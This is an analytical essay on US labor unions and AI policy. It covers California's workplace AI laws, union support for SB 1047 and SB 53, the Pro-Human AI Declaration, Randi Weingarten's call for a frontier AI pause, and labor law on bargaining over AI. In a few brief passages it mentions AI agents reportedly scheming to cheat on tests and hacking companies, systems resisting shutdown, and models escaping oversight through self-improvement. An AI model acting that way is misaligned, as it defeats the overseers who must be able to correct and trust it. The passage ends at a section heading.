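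According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), members of Congress had put forward three proposals on frontier AI by early December that would leave stronger state laws in place. One of them, the SAFE AI Act, would let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow. The AFL-CIO could support such a bill without giving up anything it has asked for, although its eight principles don't commit it to do so.

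### What California passed

The federation has won its clearest victories in state legislatures. Shuler joined labor leaders from California, Iowa, Nevada, Georgia and North Carolina in Sacramento to call for state rules, according to the AFL-CIO's *Labor Leaders Call on State Governments to Protect Workers from AI*. In June 2026, Chrissy Lynch, president of the Massachusetts AFL-CIO, was still complaining that Governor Newsom's executive order on AI offered "just more research," according to Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* (2026).

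The complaint was soon out of date. On 30 September Newsom, who had vetoed both of the Teamsters' truck bills, signed a group of union-backed bills that the California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) called the strongest AI guardrails in the country:

- SB 947 bars employers from using AI to discipline or fire workers without human oversight and corroborating data.
- SB 951 requires more information about layoffs that AI causes.
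- AB 1883 bans AI surveillance that tries to infer workers' emotions or collects data from their brains.
- AB 1331 bans AI surveillance in workplace bathrooms.
- AB 1979, which the California Nurses Association sponsored, keeps clinical decisions with licensed professionals.

Earlier that month, Newsom had signed bills that prevent AI from replacing faculty at California State University and require public school employees to be human. Another bill he signed gives customers the right to reach a human representative within 15 minutes.

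SB 947 is good evidence of unions' political influence. Newsom vetoed an earlier version, SB 7, in 2025, and Shuler says companies spent millions of dollars to defeat the 2026 bills. The legislature may have softened the text to win Newsom over, but unions still got him to sign a law on automated firing a year after he refused one. The Teamsters are outside the AFL-CIO but worked with its state branch as a cosponsor of the bill.

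These rules all govern how organizations use AI on workers, patients, students or customers, and they would apply in the same way if AI companies stopped training new models.

### Making the industry pay

Senator Mark Kelly's Make AI Work for Americans Act would create an industry-funded AI Horizon Fund to support job training, apprenticeships and people who lose their jobs. *Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act* (Office of Senator Mark Kelly, 2026) includes endorsements from Sean O'Brien, president of the Teamsters, and Weingarten. O'Brien praised the bill for creating "pathways to protect workers" as their jobs change. Weingarten welcomed a "Big Tech tax" that would go directly to workers and communities.

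The bill is closer to the dockworkers' 1960 bargain than to any of the three kinds of limit. AI companies could build and sell whatever they liked, but would pay into a fund to help affected workers. The fund could create a conflict of interest, since it would shrink if the AI industry did. Unions whose members relied on it for retraining might hesitate to support a long pause.

Weingarten endorsed Kelly's bill in September and called for a pause less than ten weeks later, evidently seeing no contradiction. The positions are compatible if the fund is for jobs that existing AI threatens and the pause is for systems that might cause a catastrophe.

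### What the federation's poll measured

The AFL-CIO released a poll in May 2026 to show that workers support its program. It sponsored the research and worked with the polling firm David Binder Research. According to the AFL-CIO's *New Polling*, more than 90 percent of working people favor protections for jobs and privacy, and 94 percent said workers should know if an employer uses AI to watch them. Only 7 percent of those with jobs said their employer had disclosed how or when it does so, and 70 percent said it had not.

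The press release doesn't include the sample size or the exact questions, which are in a separate memo. It also mixes the new poll with focus groups and surveys by another firm, Data for Progress, so it isn't always clear where a result came from. *Voters Demand AI Guardrails and Trust Labor to Lead* summarizes one of those surveys, in which 85 percent of voters agreed that workers must know if AI is monitoring them. The difference between that figure and the 94 percent on nearly the same question could easily come from the wording or from the people each firm reached.

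Either figure is a large majority, so the exact number hardly matters. A bigger problem is that people tend to agree with a protection when a pollster mentions no tradeoff. The pollster would have learned more about how much workers want human review of firings by asking whether they would accept a smaller raise in exchange for it.

The federation also reported that unions were the only institution with positive net trust on AI, at plus 26 points. That trust could help a union leader who wanted to speak about frontier models. But none of the release's findings concerns slowing or pausing AI development, so Shuler's claim that the results are "a mandate to deliver" applies at most to the workplace program.

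### Silence on frontier models

In its eight principles and the AI section of Resolution 7, the AFL-CIO doesn't call for a pause, a cap on computing power or government approval before training, and it doesn't mention superintelligence or recursive self-improvement. The federation does describe unregulated AI as a danger to safety, privacy and democracy beyond the workplace, but its examples are harms that existing systems can cause, such as deepfakes and discriminatory pricing.

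The AFL-CIO could endorse a pause without contradicting itself, because it wants workers to decide "whether" companies develop AI. The wording may be deliberately loose, so that a teacher can read it as support for a pause and an electrician can read it as a call for a say in how employers use new tools. *Labor unions nationwide are navigating the explosive growth of AI* (Hsu and Martin, 2026) reports that unions are still working out where they stand, while the building trades already benefit from the data center boom. If the AFL-CIO made a specific demand to limit frontier development, it would have to find out how many of its affiliates disagree.

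The AFL-CIO's next regular convention is due in 2030, but its executive council can set policy before then. A council statement supporting Weingarten would be a significant change. For now, an affiliate that wants a limit on AI development has to ask for it in its own name.

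## Unions that have asked for limits on AI development

SAG-AFTRA and the AFT have each asked, in their own names, for legal limits on how companies build frontier AI. Between 2024 and 2026, their requests became stronger but less specific, moving from a bill that would have set safety conditions for very expensive models to a call for a pause. It isn't clear that union members voted on any of these requests.

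### The actors and SB 1047

California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Before training such a model, a company would have had to protect it against theft, make sure the company could shut it down, and write a safety plan that included tests. If the tests showed an unreasonable risk that the model would help someone kill large numbers of people, the company could not have released it. This was a mild limit on development, because a careful company could meet the conditions and no official had to approve the training run.

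SAG-AFTRA wrote to Governor Newsom in support of the bill, according to The Verge's *Actors union and women's groups push Gavin Newsom* (2024). The union mentioned AI-enabled cyberattacks on infrastructure and bioweapons development, and harms its members already knew, such as deepfake pornography and stolen likenesses. It called the bill "a measured first step." SEIU, which has nearly two million members, also supported it.

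The actors had a more direct interest in two other bills, which regulated digital replicas. Newsom signed both that September at SAG-AFTRA's Los Angeles headquarters, The Verge reported. The union's president, Fran Drescher, and its chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, also signed an open letter from Hollywood figures asking Newsom to approve SB 1047, according to Government Technology. The signers thanked Newsom for the replica bills but wrote that SB 1047 was "not about protecting artists."

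This is fairly good evidence that the union's leaders cared about frontier safety. They already had the laws their members needed most, and they risked annoying a governor who had just done them a favor. But sending a letter takes little effort, and the union didn't have to give up anything in a contract to do it.

Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic wrote that its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Opponents warned that AI companies would leave California and that the United States would lose its lead to China. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He argued that a law covering only the most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller models might be just as dangerous.

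Within a few weeks, the same governor approved the union's own bills and rejected the frontier bill. A politician can apparently stay friendly with a union without limiting AI development, as long as the union's main priorities are other issues.

### Later state laws

Newsom signed a successor bill, SB 53, a year after the veto (Governor of California, 2025). It is "much narrower than its predecessor," according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). It applies mainly to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue whose models took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. These developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state.

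SB 53 does not specify how safe a model has to be. A company could publish a weak safety plan, follow it and keep training more capable models. The law is therefore a transparency rule, and unions that supported it were not supporting a limit on development.

The law gives some AI workers protection that unions would normally want. A developer cannot retaliate against an employee responsible for safety who tells the state's attorney general about a specific and substantial danger to the public. An earlier version also protected contractors, but legislators removed that protection.

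SB 53 also gives labor organizations three of the 14 seats on a group that would plan a public computing cluster, if the legislature funds it. This is the law's only formal role for unions, and it involves helping to expand AI research, since the cluster is meant to give more researchers access to computing power.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed labor in the large coalition behind SB 53, alongside AI safety groups and Anthropic. Labor's support could have ranged from a letter to months of lobbying. In California, a bill's sponsors are outside groups that help write and promote it. None of SB 53's three official sponsors was a union, but unions did sponsor the state's 2026 laws on automated firing and clinical decisions. Unions seem willing to publicly support laws on frontier AI while putting most of their effort into workplace laws.

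It's less clear what unions did for New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025. It also requires large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026), the lead sponsors of three state laws cited reports of AI agents that schemed to cheat on tests and hacked real companies, and called this a warning shot.

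### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

In January 2026 the Future of Life Institute gathered about 90 political, religious, labor and civic leaders in New Orleans to agree on principles for AI. Nguyen (2026), in *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance*, reports that the organizers deliberately invited nobody from the AI industry. Each position in the final document had the approval of at least 94 percent of attendees.

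The result was the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), published on 4 March. The AFT, SAG-AFTRA and the AFL-CIO Tech Institute signed it, as did Weingarten personally. Other individual signers ranged from Steve Bannon, a former strategist for President Trump, to Susan Rice, a national security adviser to President Obama.

One of the declaration's 33 principles would prohibit the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, until there was both "broad scientific consensus" that companies could build it safely and controllably and "strong public buy-in." Most of the other principles concern subjects such as child safety, privacy and companies' liability for harm.

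This clause would be hard to enforce. Suppose a company trains a slightly better model every six months and never announces that it is building superintelligence. Each model might be legal when training begins, and nobody would know which one was superintelligent until the company tested it. A regulator would need a proxy it could measure beforehand, such as the computing power used in training, but the declaration doesn't provide one. It also doesn't specify who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus.

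Another principle would forbid companies from designing AI systems that can "autonomously self-improve." The worry is that a system could build a better version of itself, which could build a better one still, until capabilities rose faster than people could test them. The principle includes no condition for lifting this ban. The same sentence would also forbid systems that copy themselves, resist being shut down or control weapons of mass destruction.

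The declaration also calls for independent review before the development of highly autonomous systems that people might not be able to control. The reviewers would have the power to prohibit a system. This resembles a licensing scheme and would probably be easier to write into law than a ban on superintelligence.

Signing the declaration only weakly commits a union to any of these clauses. In the printed version, the Future of Life Institute wrote in its introduction to the principles that signatories agreed with their "spirit." A union could have signed because of the principles on children or privacy and later stayed neutral on a bill to ban superintelligence.

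The signature did not commit the AFL-CIO either. Nguyen's article originally listed the federation as a signatory, based on information from the Future of Life Institute, but was corrected because the Tech Institute is a separate entity. No other large national union is among the more than 200 organizations on the list. National Nurses United, SEIU, the Teamsters and the Writers Guild are not on it.

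Weingarten signed the declaration and helped draft it, although she couldn't attend the New Orleans meeting. She told Nguyen that the Future of Life Institute and the AFT had been on "parallel tracks" without knowing it. She saw the declaration as the basis for a coalition that could put more pressure on legislators than a teachers' union could alone.

The institute also surveyed 1,004 likely voters, and 69 percent wanted superintelligence prohibited until proven safe. If AFT members think roughly like other voters, Weingarten would face little opposition from them on this subject. But the institute was testing its own principles, and support might be lower if a pollster asked about the medical advances or investment returns people could lose.

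### From "engage" to "pause"

The AFT's president, Weingarten, was once less hostile to the race for more capable AI. In July 2025 she told members, "If we want it to be better, we have to engage," according to Education Week (2025). In spring 2026, she wrote in *The Race Around AI* that she was not calling for a ban on AI "or a bonfire of the Chromebooks."

By 27 May she wanted limits on deployment, with schools cutting back sharply on students' use of screens and AI. Less than a year earlier, the union had been asking for a "seat at the table" with AI companies (Sparks, 2026).

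In September Weingarten spoke more about AI safety in general. On the 15th she appeared on a panel at the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington, a follow-up to the declaration that the Future of Life Institute organized. Five days later, in the American Federation of Teachers' *AI safety must be the priority* (2026), she urged officials to make safety as important as innovation, a much milder request than what came next.

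The pause Weingarten demanded on 1 December would cover developing and deploying frontier AI systems that pose "potentially catastrophic or existential risks," and would last until "meaningful, enforceable and independently verified safeguards" were in place. She also wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement, which she defined as AI systems independently improving their own capabilities in ways that could escape meaningful human oversight. She gave no condition for ending the ban.

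She rejected voluntary promises, complained that elected leaders were failing to govern, and asked for enforceable public standards. So she wants governments to impose the pause on AI companies, whether or not the companies agree. She didn't address the call to a particular company, agency or committee of Congress.

| Request | What it would limit | When the limit would end |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, backed by SAG-AFTRA and SEIU | Training very expensive models without a safety plan and a way to shut them down | No end date |
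| Declaration, on superintelligence | Developing superintelligence | Scientific consensus and public support |
| Declaration, on self-improvement | Designing systems that improve themselves autonomously | No end date |
| Weingarten, on frontier AI | Developing or deploying potentially catastrophic systems | Independently verified safeguards |
| Weingarten, on self-improvement | Recursive self-improvement beyond human oversight | No end date |

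Weingarten's call leaves out several important details, including which systems the pause would cover. A company could argue that its next model posed no catastrophic risk and carry on. Legislators could close this gap by borrowing SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, which uses the same thresholds for deaths, injuries and damage as the draft Great American AI Act. Under that definition, the harm would have to come from a single incident involving certain dangers, such as help with a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's control. A strict regulator might find that nearly every new frontier model posed such a risk.

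The prohibition on recursive self-improvement also needs a boundary. If an engineer asks a model to fix a bug in the company's training software, a person is still doing most of the thinking. But suppose a thousand copies of the model spend a weekend designing, running and judging experiments for its successor, and a manager approves the results on Monday. Under Weingarten's definition, whether this counts as recursive self-improvement depends on whether the copies acted "independently" and whether the manager's approval is meaningful oversight, as a company would claim.

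Weingarten also didn't say whether the United States should pause if China did not. She wrote only that competition among nations must not become an excuse for failing to protect the public. Critics raised the same problem with SB 1047, a much weaker measure, so any union that lobbied for a pause would need a fuller answer.

Weingarten's demand closely followed that of her coalition partner. In September, Brakel (2026), the Future of Life Institute's policy director, responded to a joint statement by heads of state on controlling frontier models. In *We must pressure AI companies*, Brakel wanted companies to limit their use of recursive self-improvement immediately. Two months later, Weingarten went further and asked for a prohibition.

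### Who stands behind the call?

Weingarten wrote "I am calling" for a pause and cited no vote by AFT members, convention delegates or the union's executive council. Her statement is therefore not evidence that all 1.8 million AFT members support a pause.

She has a strong position within the union. Education Week's *The American Federation of Teachers Has Outlined its Latest Priorities* (2026) reports that more than 3,000 delegates attended its convention in July and reelected her for a tenth term. Delegates could have known that she had signed a declaration against superintelligence four months earlier, but she had not yet called for a pause. They also choose a president for many other reasons, including pay, school funding and her opposition to the Trump administration.

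The convention meets every two years, so delegates may have to wait until 2028 to vote on her call, though the executive council could endorse it sooner. After either vote, a successor would find the demand harder to drop, and AFT lobbyists would know to spend time on it.

A budget for winning a pause would be more convincing, but Weingarten announced none. *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute planned to spend up to $8 million on advertising for its "Protect What's Human" campaign, but that was the institute's money. Weingarten also didn't propose raising the subject in contract talks, where AFT locals would negotiate with school districts, hospitals and state governments that don't train frontier models.

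It isn't clear that any other national union has endorsed the call. Few would have had time to take a formal position in the first days of December, so their silence so far is weak evidence that they disagree. Silence through the spring would be stronger evidence, because by then SAG-AFTRA and the AFL-CIO Tech Institute in particular would have had time to decide whether they still supported the declaration's clauses on superintelligence and self-improvement.

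It's also unclear which unions, if any, back the three frontier AI proposals that members of Congress had put forward by early December. Weingarten did not tie her call to any of them, and they would meet her demand to very different degrees. The FRONTIER Act, as Transformer described it, sets no binding federal safety standards, so it would not give her the enforceable safeguards she wants. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, but the company could train the model and use it internally before then. The SAFE AI Act comes closest because it would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

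If the AFT endorsed the SAFE AI Act and lobbied for it, that would be a better sign of the union's intentions than a second essay. SAG-AFTRA's support for SB 1047 was stronger than Weingarten's call in one respect, because Newsom could have signed that bill into law.

### Would a pause protect jobs?

Supporters of a broad coalition hope that unions worried about unemployment and scientists worried about extinction could both support a pause in AI development, since more capable models might increase both risks. If this argument is right, self-interest would give unions a reason to keep fighting for a pause long after the public had lost interest.

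Whether a pause in AI development would protect union members' jobs depends on which models would replace them. Suppose a union has 1,000 members. Existing models could replace 200 of them once employers have bought the software and reorganized the work, and more capable models could replace another 300. A three-year pause would protect the 300 for roughly three years, but not the 200. Those 200 might even lose their jobs sooner, since an AI company that couldn't train a better model would probably assign more of its engineers to selling the ones it had.

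Employers often take years to make full use of a new technology, so many workers may be in the same situation as the 200. The twelve nurses at Montefiore lost their positions after the hospital adopted software for sending records to insurers. A pause on potentially catastrophic models probably would not have saved those positions.

Even when a job's survival depends on future technology, it may not depend on frontier AI. An actor might lose work to a better video generator even if it couldn't design a virus or hack a bank. Weingarten's pause would not obviously apply to that generator, or to the software in a driverless truck.

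The shared interest is strongest in office work. A model that can run a company's accounts for a week without supervision may also be able to run a week-long hacking campaign, because the abilities to plan, use software and recover from mistakes are useful for both. A limit on building such models would therefore give members of an accountants' or civil servants' union some protection against both unemployment and catastrophe.

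Teachers' jobs are less obviously at stake. Schools employ teachers partly because young children need an adult in the room, however well a computer can explain subtraction. A more capable model might still threaten the jobs of tutors and university lecturers, whom the AFT also represents. But job protection doesn't seem to fully explain Weingarten's call, which makes it more believable that she is worried about safety.

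A pause could also help workers by giving them time. Hollywood's writers and actors have contracts that run until 2030, with AI rules that their unions negotiated for the technology of 2026. If models improve a great deal, those rules may be badly out of date before either union can strike to change them. Even a two-year pause would reduce that risk. It would also give legislatures time to pass the laws on layoffs and retraining that unions already want, though employers might use that time to adopt existing tools.

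The two groups would disagree about when to end the pause. Suppose independent inspectors verified that a new model was safe from theft, misuse and loss of control. By Weingarten's own standard, the pause should then end, even if the model could do the work of half the country's bookkeepers. A scientist concerned only about catastrophe would be satisfied, but a bookkeepers' union would want to keep the pause and would have a strong incentive to argue that the safeguards were still inadequate.

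### Do warnings of catastrophe distract from present harms?

Some researchers who study AI's effects on society think talk of extinction helps AI companies. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two coauthors replied that the letter dwelt on hypothetical risks and ignored harms already happening, including worker exploitation and the theft of data to build AI products. Both are traditional union concerns, so unions have particular reason to take the objection seriously.

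Some evidence suggests that concern about AI catastrophes does not distract people from AI's immediate harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) ran three survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants who read headlines about AI catastrophes became more worried about catastrophes, but no less worried about bias, misinformation and other immediate problems. However, the experiments measured individuals' opinions, and a union with four lobbyists faces a stricter tradeoff because they have less time for automated firing when they work on superintelligence.

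So far the unions don't seem to have neglected existing harms. SAG-AFTRA won its two replica laws in the same month that it lobbied for SB 1047. The AFT announced its school privacy standard with Microsoft in September 2026, while Weingarten was speaking out on frontier safety. Her December call also mentioned children's data and limits on screens. Weingarten wrote that the AFT was starting parallel work on AI in higher education and developing frameworks for health care and public services.

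This reply is easier to make while the unions spend so little time on frontier safety. If the AFT budgeted several million dollars to campaign for a pause, it would have to take the money from something else, and members could reasonably ask what. That would strengthen the objection, although the spending would also show that the union meant what it had asked for.

### Would unions ask for the wrong limits?

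People who worry about catastrophic risk might fear that unions would push for rules that protect jobs but do little for safety. For example, a senator could offer the AFT a federal ban on replacing teachers with AI if it dropped its demand for a pause. The union would be tempted, and many of its members would think it foolish to refuse. Newsom's treatment of SAG-AFTRA in 2024 suggests that politicians don't need to make such an offer openly.

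Others might fear that a pause would be so broad that it would hold up useful research. Weingarten tried to prevent this by distinguishing dangerous autonomous systems from AI that helps people do their jobs. But a general-purpose model that helps scientists may also be dangerous, and a regulator could not stop its training for hackers without also stopping it for scientists.

The union's best reply is that it doesn't have to design the limits itself. The declaration's signers include the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and the Future of Life Institute has staff who work on the details. The unions mainly add members and contacts with politicians. A teachers' union can support stricter air pollution rules without knowing how to measure soot, and it can support AI safety tests on much the same basis.

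That reply works only if the AFT listens to its experts when their advice conflicts with members' interests. The union has not yet had to make that choice, because nobody has offered it a bill that would trade one kind of limit for the other.

### The AFT's company-funded academy

In July 2025 the AFT and its New York City affiliate, the United Federation of Teachers, founded the National Academy for AI Instruction with $23 million over five years from three AI companies. Microsoft promised $12.5 million, OpenAI $10 million (part of it in technical help), and Anthropic $500,000 for the first year. The academy aims to train 400,000 educators to use AI.

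Some members disliked this from the start. In September 2025 two United Federation of Teachers chapter leaders published *An Open Letter to AFT President Randi Weingarten* (DeAngelis, 2025), complaining that the union had launched the academy with little input from ordinary members. One of them delivered it to Weingarten by hand, along with a copy of *Empire of AI*, Karen Hao's critical book about OpenAI.

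The suspicion is reasonable, because every teacher who learns to plan lessons with a company's chatbot is a potential customer and may recommend it to a school. The companies may also hope that a union will be gentler with its funders. In March 2026, less than three weeks after the declaration came out, OpenAI's *Building an AI-Ready Workforce* (2026) featured Weingarten in conversation with the company's head of global policy and Sean McGarvey, the leader of the building trades.

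The companies' funding did not keep Weingarten from calling for sharp limits on AI use by students, some of whom are the companies' future customers, and then for a pause on the kind of research that OpenAI and Anthropic exist to do. The funding also comes to only about $2.50 a year for each AFT member, too little for the union to depend on. The three companies also want different policies. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, while Anthropic gave it qualified support and later backed SB 53.

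Weingarten argues that working with companies has allowed the AFT to impose conditions on them. Its school standard requires a company to make binding commitments on student data and safety and to have an independent body certify them. She presented this as a model for frontier AI, where she also wants binding promises that outsiders can check. A school can refuse to buy from a company without a certificate, but customers cannot prevent a training run by refusing to buy, so a frontier standard would need government backing.

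The academy could still influence the AFT less visibly, for example by making union staff reluctant to name a funder in a campaign. Weingarten wrote that her call for a pause was not a call to walk away from companies willing to accept "real, binding safeguards." By that reasoning, the union ought to walk away from a funder that refuses them. If OpenAI or Anthropic trained a more capable model next year without such safeguards and the AFT gave up that company's money, that would be the first real cost to the union of its position on frontier AI.

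## Can a union lawfully bargain for limits on AI development?

Weingarten wants governments to impose a pause. A union could also try to win limits on AI development by bargaining with employers, but in the US private sector the law leaves it little room. A union may ask an employer for almost anything lawful, but it may strike only over subjects close to its members' own jobs, and it usually can't lawfully get an employer to promise to boycott another company. The courts and the NLRB developed these rules in disputes over cleaning crews, wooden doors and shipping containers, so applying them to frontier AI takes some guesswork.

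### What a union can insist on

The line between mandatory and permissive subjects of bargaining comes from a case in which an employer demanded too much. In 1953 a division of Borg-Warner in Wooster, Ohio, told the United Automobile Workers that it would not sign a contract without two clauses. One required a secret vote of all employees on the company's last offer before any strike. The other recognized only the union's local branch, not the international union, which was the employees' certified representative. The workers struck in March, and the local gave in in May.

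In *Labor Board v. Borg-Warner Corp.* (1958), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a company broke the law by refusing to sign a contract without two clauses that did not concern wages, hours or other terms and conditions of employment. The clauses were lawful, and the company could propose them. But by insisting on them, it had in effect refused to bargain over wages, hours and other employment terms.

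That decision helped a union, but the rule also restrains unions. A union can enforce a clause on a permissive subject like any other once the employer agrees to it, but it can't hold up the contract or strike to get that agreement. So a union's power to press any AI demand depends heavily on whether the demand counts as a condition of employment.

### Which business decisions are open to bargaining

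The U.S. Supreme Court sided with a union in *Fibreboard Paper Products Corp. v. National Labor Relations Board* (1964). Four days before a contract expired, a manufacturer in Emeryville, California, told its maintenance workers' union that an outside contractor would take over their work. The company expected to save about $225,000 a year, largely through lower benefits, tighter schedules and stricter work quotas. The Court held that the company should have bargained with the union before contracting out the work. It reasoned that the same work would continue in the same plant, that the decision involved no capital investment, and that labor costs were a problem well suited to bargaining. The Court also upheld an order to rehire the workers with back pay.

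Justice Potter Stewart agreed with the result but worried that it might be applied too broadly. In a concurrence joined by two other justices, he wrote that employers should have no duty to bargain over decisions at the "core of entrepreneurial control," even when people lose their jobs as a result. His examples included investing in labor-saving machinery and choosing what to produce.

His opinion was not binding, but a majority borrowed from it 17 years later. A cleaning company had a contract at a Brooklyn nursing home, which was paying it a fee of $250 a week on top of labor costs. The company wanted $500, didn't get it, and pulled out, dismissing about 35 workers who had just voted for a union. It refused to discuss the decision with the union. In *First National Maintenance Corp. v. NLRB* (1981), the U.S. Supreme Court sorted management decisions into three groups:

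- Choices about advertising, financing, or "product type and design" affect employment only indirectly, so the employer need not bargain over them.
- Layoff order, production quotas and work rules are almost entirely about employment, so it must.
- Some decisions eliminate jobs directly but are really about the direction of the business. The employer must bargain over these only if the benefit to labor relations outweighs the burden on the business.

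The company's decision about the nursing home belonged to the last group, and the Court found that the burden of bargaining over it outweighed the benefit. The company still had to bargain at a meaningful time over the decision's effects, such as severance pay. In a footnote, the Court declined to say how its test would apply to automation.

The closest precedent for an AI laboratory is probably *Otis Elevator*, which the NLRB decided in 1984. Otis had moved research and development from a site in Mahwah, New Jersey, to its parent company's research center in Connecticut. The NLRB first ruled that Otis should have bargained over the move, but reversed itself after *First National Maintenance*. Its members gave different reasons. Under the lead opinion, Otis did not have to bargain because its decision was based on a change in the nature or direction of the business rather than on labor costs.

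This test gave employers considerable latitude. In *Local 2179, United Steelworkers of America v. National Labor Relations Board* (1987), the Fifth Circuit upheld its use against workers at a steel barrel plant in New Orleans. Their employer complained in 1981 that it paid up to $4 an hour more than its competitors, and it began looking for a new site in 1982, shortly after the union refused concessions. But the plant was also old, cramped and prone to flooding, and customers or inspectors had rejected about 40 percent of its recent output. Labor costs were therefore important but not decisive, so the company had no duty to bargain over the closure.

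Four years later, in a dispute over moving a hog slaughtering operation, the NLRB replaced its test for relocations with one that is easier for unions to meet (*Dubuque Packing Co*). If the work stays basically the same, the employer must now normally bargain over the move, unless it can show that labor costs played no part or that the union could not have offered enough to change its mind. A company might have to bargain under this rule if it moved its AI researchers to a cheaper city, but probably not if it assigned them to a different model. The NLRB has treated a television station's decision to produce an extra news program as a choice for management, and a decision to develop a new AI model looks similar.

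### New technology and the current Labor Board

The law is clearer on technology used to monitor workers. The NLRB ruled in 1997 that Colgate-Palmolive had to bargain before installing hidden cameras in a workplace. In *Endurance Environmental Solutions* (December 2024), it applied the same principle to cameras that a waste hauler had pointed at its truck drivers.

The more important part of *Endurance* concerned contracts that give management general powers. Many contracts let an employer change equipment or methods, and a hospital could argue that such a clause covers AI. Under *Endurance*, the clause lets the hospital act without bargaining only if the union clearly and unmistakably gave up its right to bargain over that kind of change. From 2019 until *Endurance* in 2024, the NLRB asked only whether the change fell within the general scope of the clause. A union that signed a broad clause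 in 2022, before most hospitals were considering chatbots, is much better off under the *Endurance* rule.

That rule may not last. In August 2026 the Senate confirmed a third Republican member of the NLRB, and according to Law360's *Confirmations To Labor Board Set Up Policy Shift*, the agency was likely to start rethinking union-friendly precedents from President Biden's term. OnLabor's *Stanford RAs Withdraw Their Union Petition Amid Threat to Columbia* reports that a memorandum from the NLRB's general counsel that month concerned such precedents. *Endurance* is an obvious candidate for reversal. The OnLabor article also reports that resident assistants at Stanford withdrew their petition for a union rather than risk giving the NLRB a chance to overturn a 2016 decision on student workers. A union with a promising but untested argument about AI might avoid bringing it before the current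 members for the same reason.

Courts could also change what counts as a condition of employment. The Fifth Circuit accepted the *Otis* test because it was "reasonably defensible," without asking whether it was the best reading of the statute. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies in that way, so they may now be less willing to accept the NLRB's view of what the term covers, whichever side that view favors.

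### Work preservation and boycotts

Congress banned secondary boycotts in 1947. In 1959 it closed a gap by banning "hot cargo" agreements, in which an employer promises a union not to deal with another firm or handle its products. The ban has limited exceptions for construction sites and the clothing industry. It applies even if the employer is willing to sign, and a union may not strike to get such a clause. A company that loses business through an unlawful boycott can sue the union for damages.

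Read literally, the 1959 ban would cover many ordinary clauses that protect members' work. In *National Woodwork* (1967), carpenters at a Philadelphia housing project had a contract saying they would not handle doors cut and fitted at a factory. The builder ordered 3,600 of them anyway, and the carpenters refused to hang them. The Supreme Court sided with the union by five votes to four. The carpenters wanted to keep cutting and fitting doors themselves, as they traditionally had, so their dispute was with their own employer and not the door factory.

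*NLRB v. International Longshoremen's Association* (1980) extended this reasoning to a new technology. Containers let shippers pack cargo far from the docks, so the dockworkers' union won a rule that its members would load or unload certain containers that others would otherwise have loaded or unloaded within 50 miles of the port. The NLRB treated this as an attempt to take truckers' and warehouse workers' jobs. The Supreme Court said the Board should have looked first at the work dockworkers did before containers changed it, and sent the case back. The Court upheld the rule in 1985. To be lawful under these cases, an agreement must aim to preserve work that the union's members have traditionally done, and the employer who signs it must have the power to assign that work.

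Wanting to preserve members' work does not always make a union's actions lawful. According to Littler's *Two Unions Claim the Same Work*, the full Ninth Circuit recently held that a union could not use a work-preservation argument to justify its actions after the NLRB had given the disputed work to another union. Still, these cases give unions fairly solid protection when they bargain to keep machines from taking their members' tasks, but no comparable protection when they seek to change how the machines' manufacturer runs its business.

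### Political strikes and political speech

A union might reply that a pause is a political cause, so ordinary boycott law shouldn't apply. The dockworkers tested this argument in January 1980, after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. Their union's president told members to stop handling Soviet cargo. Allied International, an American company that imported Russian wood, could no longer get it unloaded and sued.

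The Supreme Court ruled unanimously in 1982 that the boycott was unlawful. The boycott hurt Allied, its shipping line and the company that unloaded the ships, though the dockworkers had no dispute with any of them. The dockworkers' motive was political and they wanted nothing for themselves, but the Court found no exception in the statute for political boycotts. It also rejected the argument that the First Amendment protected the boycott.

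The union did better in a second case from the same protest. Dockworkers in Florida refused to load a chemical bound for the Soviet Union, and their employer asked a judge to order them back to work under a no-strike clause. In *Jacksonville Bulk Terminals* (1982), the Court said the judge could not do so before an arbitrator decided whether the stoppage broke the contract, because a 1932 law restricting court orders against strikes also covers political ones. The ruling made the stoppage harder to end quickly but did not make it lawful. The union could still lose in arbitration, and the NLRB can ask a court to halt a secondary boycott.

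If the same union refused to unload chips for an AI company's data center until the company stopped training larger models, the shipping line and the port operator would be in the same position as Allied's shipping line. It's hard to see how a court could distinguish the cases unless it thought the danger from AI was so great that the statute shouldn't apply, and nothing in the 1982 decision supports such an exception.

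Speech is legally much safer. In *Eastex* (1978), workers at a paper company in Texas wanted to hand out a union newsletter on company property during their free time. The newsletter urged workers to write to legislators about a proposed state constitutional clause restricting union contracts, and criticized a presidential veto of a minimum wage increase. The Court held that federal law protected the workers because employees may try to improve their lot through politics as well as through their employer. It added that this protection ends when a cause becomes too remote from their interests as employees.

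Concern for the public may be past that point. In 2004 the NLRB found that two nursing home employees who had reported excessive heat to a state hotline were not protected, because they were worried about the residents rather than their own working conditions. An AI researcher whose leaflet says the next model will replace half the team is therefore more likely to be protected than one whose leaflet says it might kill everyone. The second leaflet also concerns the researcher's own life, but a judge may well consider that interest too general. State laws could help. California, for example, bars employers from controlling their employees' political activities.

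A one-day walkout in support of a bill in Congress would be riskier for workers than handing out leaflets. The NLRB's general counsel advised in 2008 that employers may apply their ordinary attendance rules to employees who leave work for a political cause, even when the cause concerns employment.

### A hospital must bargain before it adopts AI

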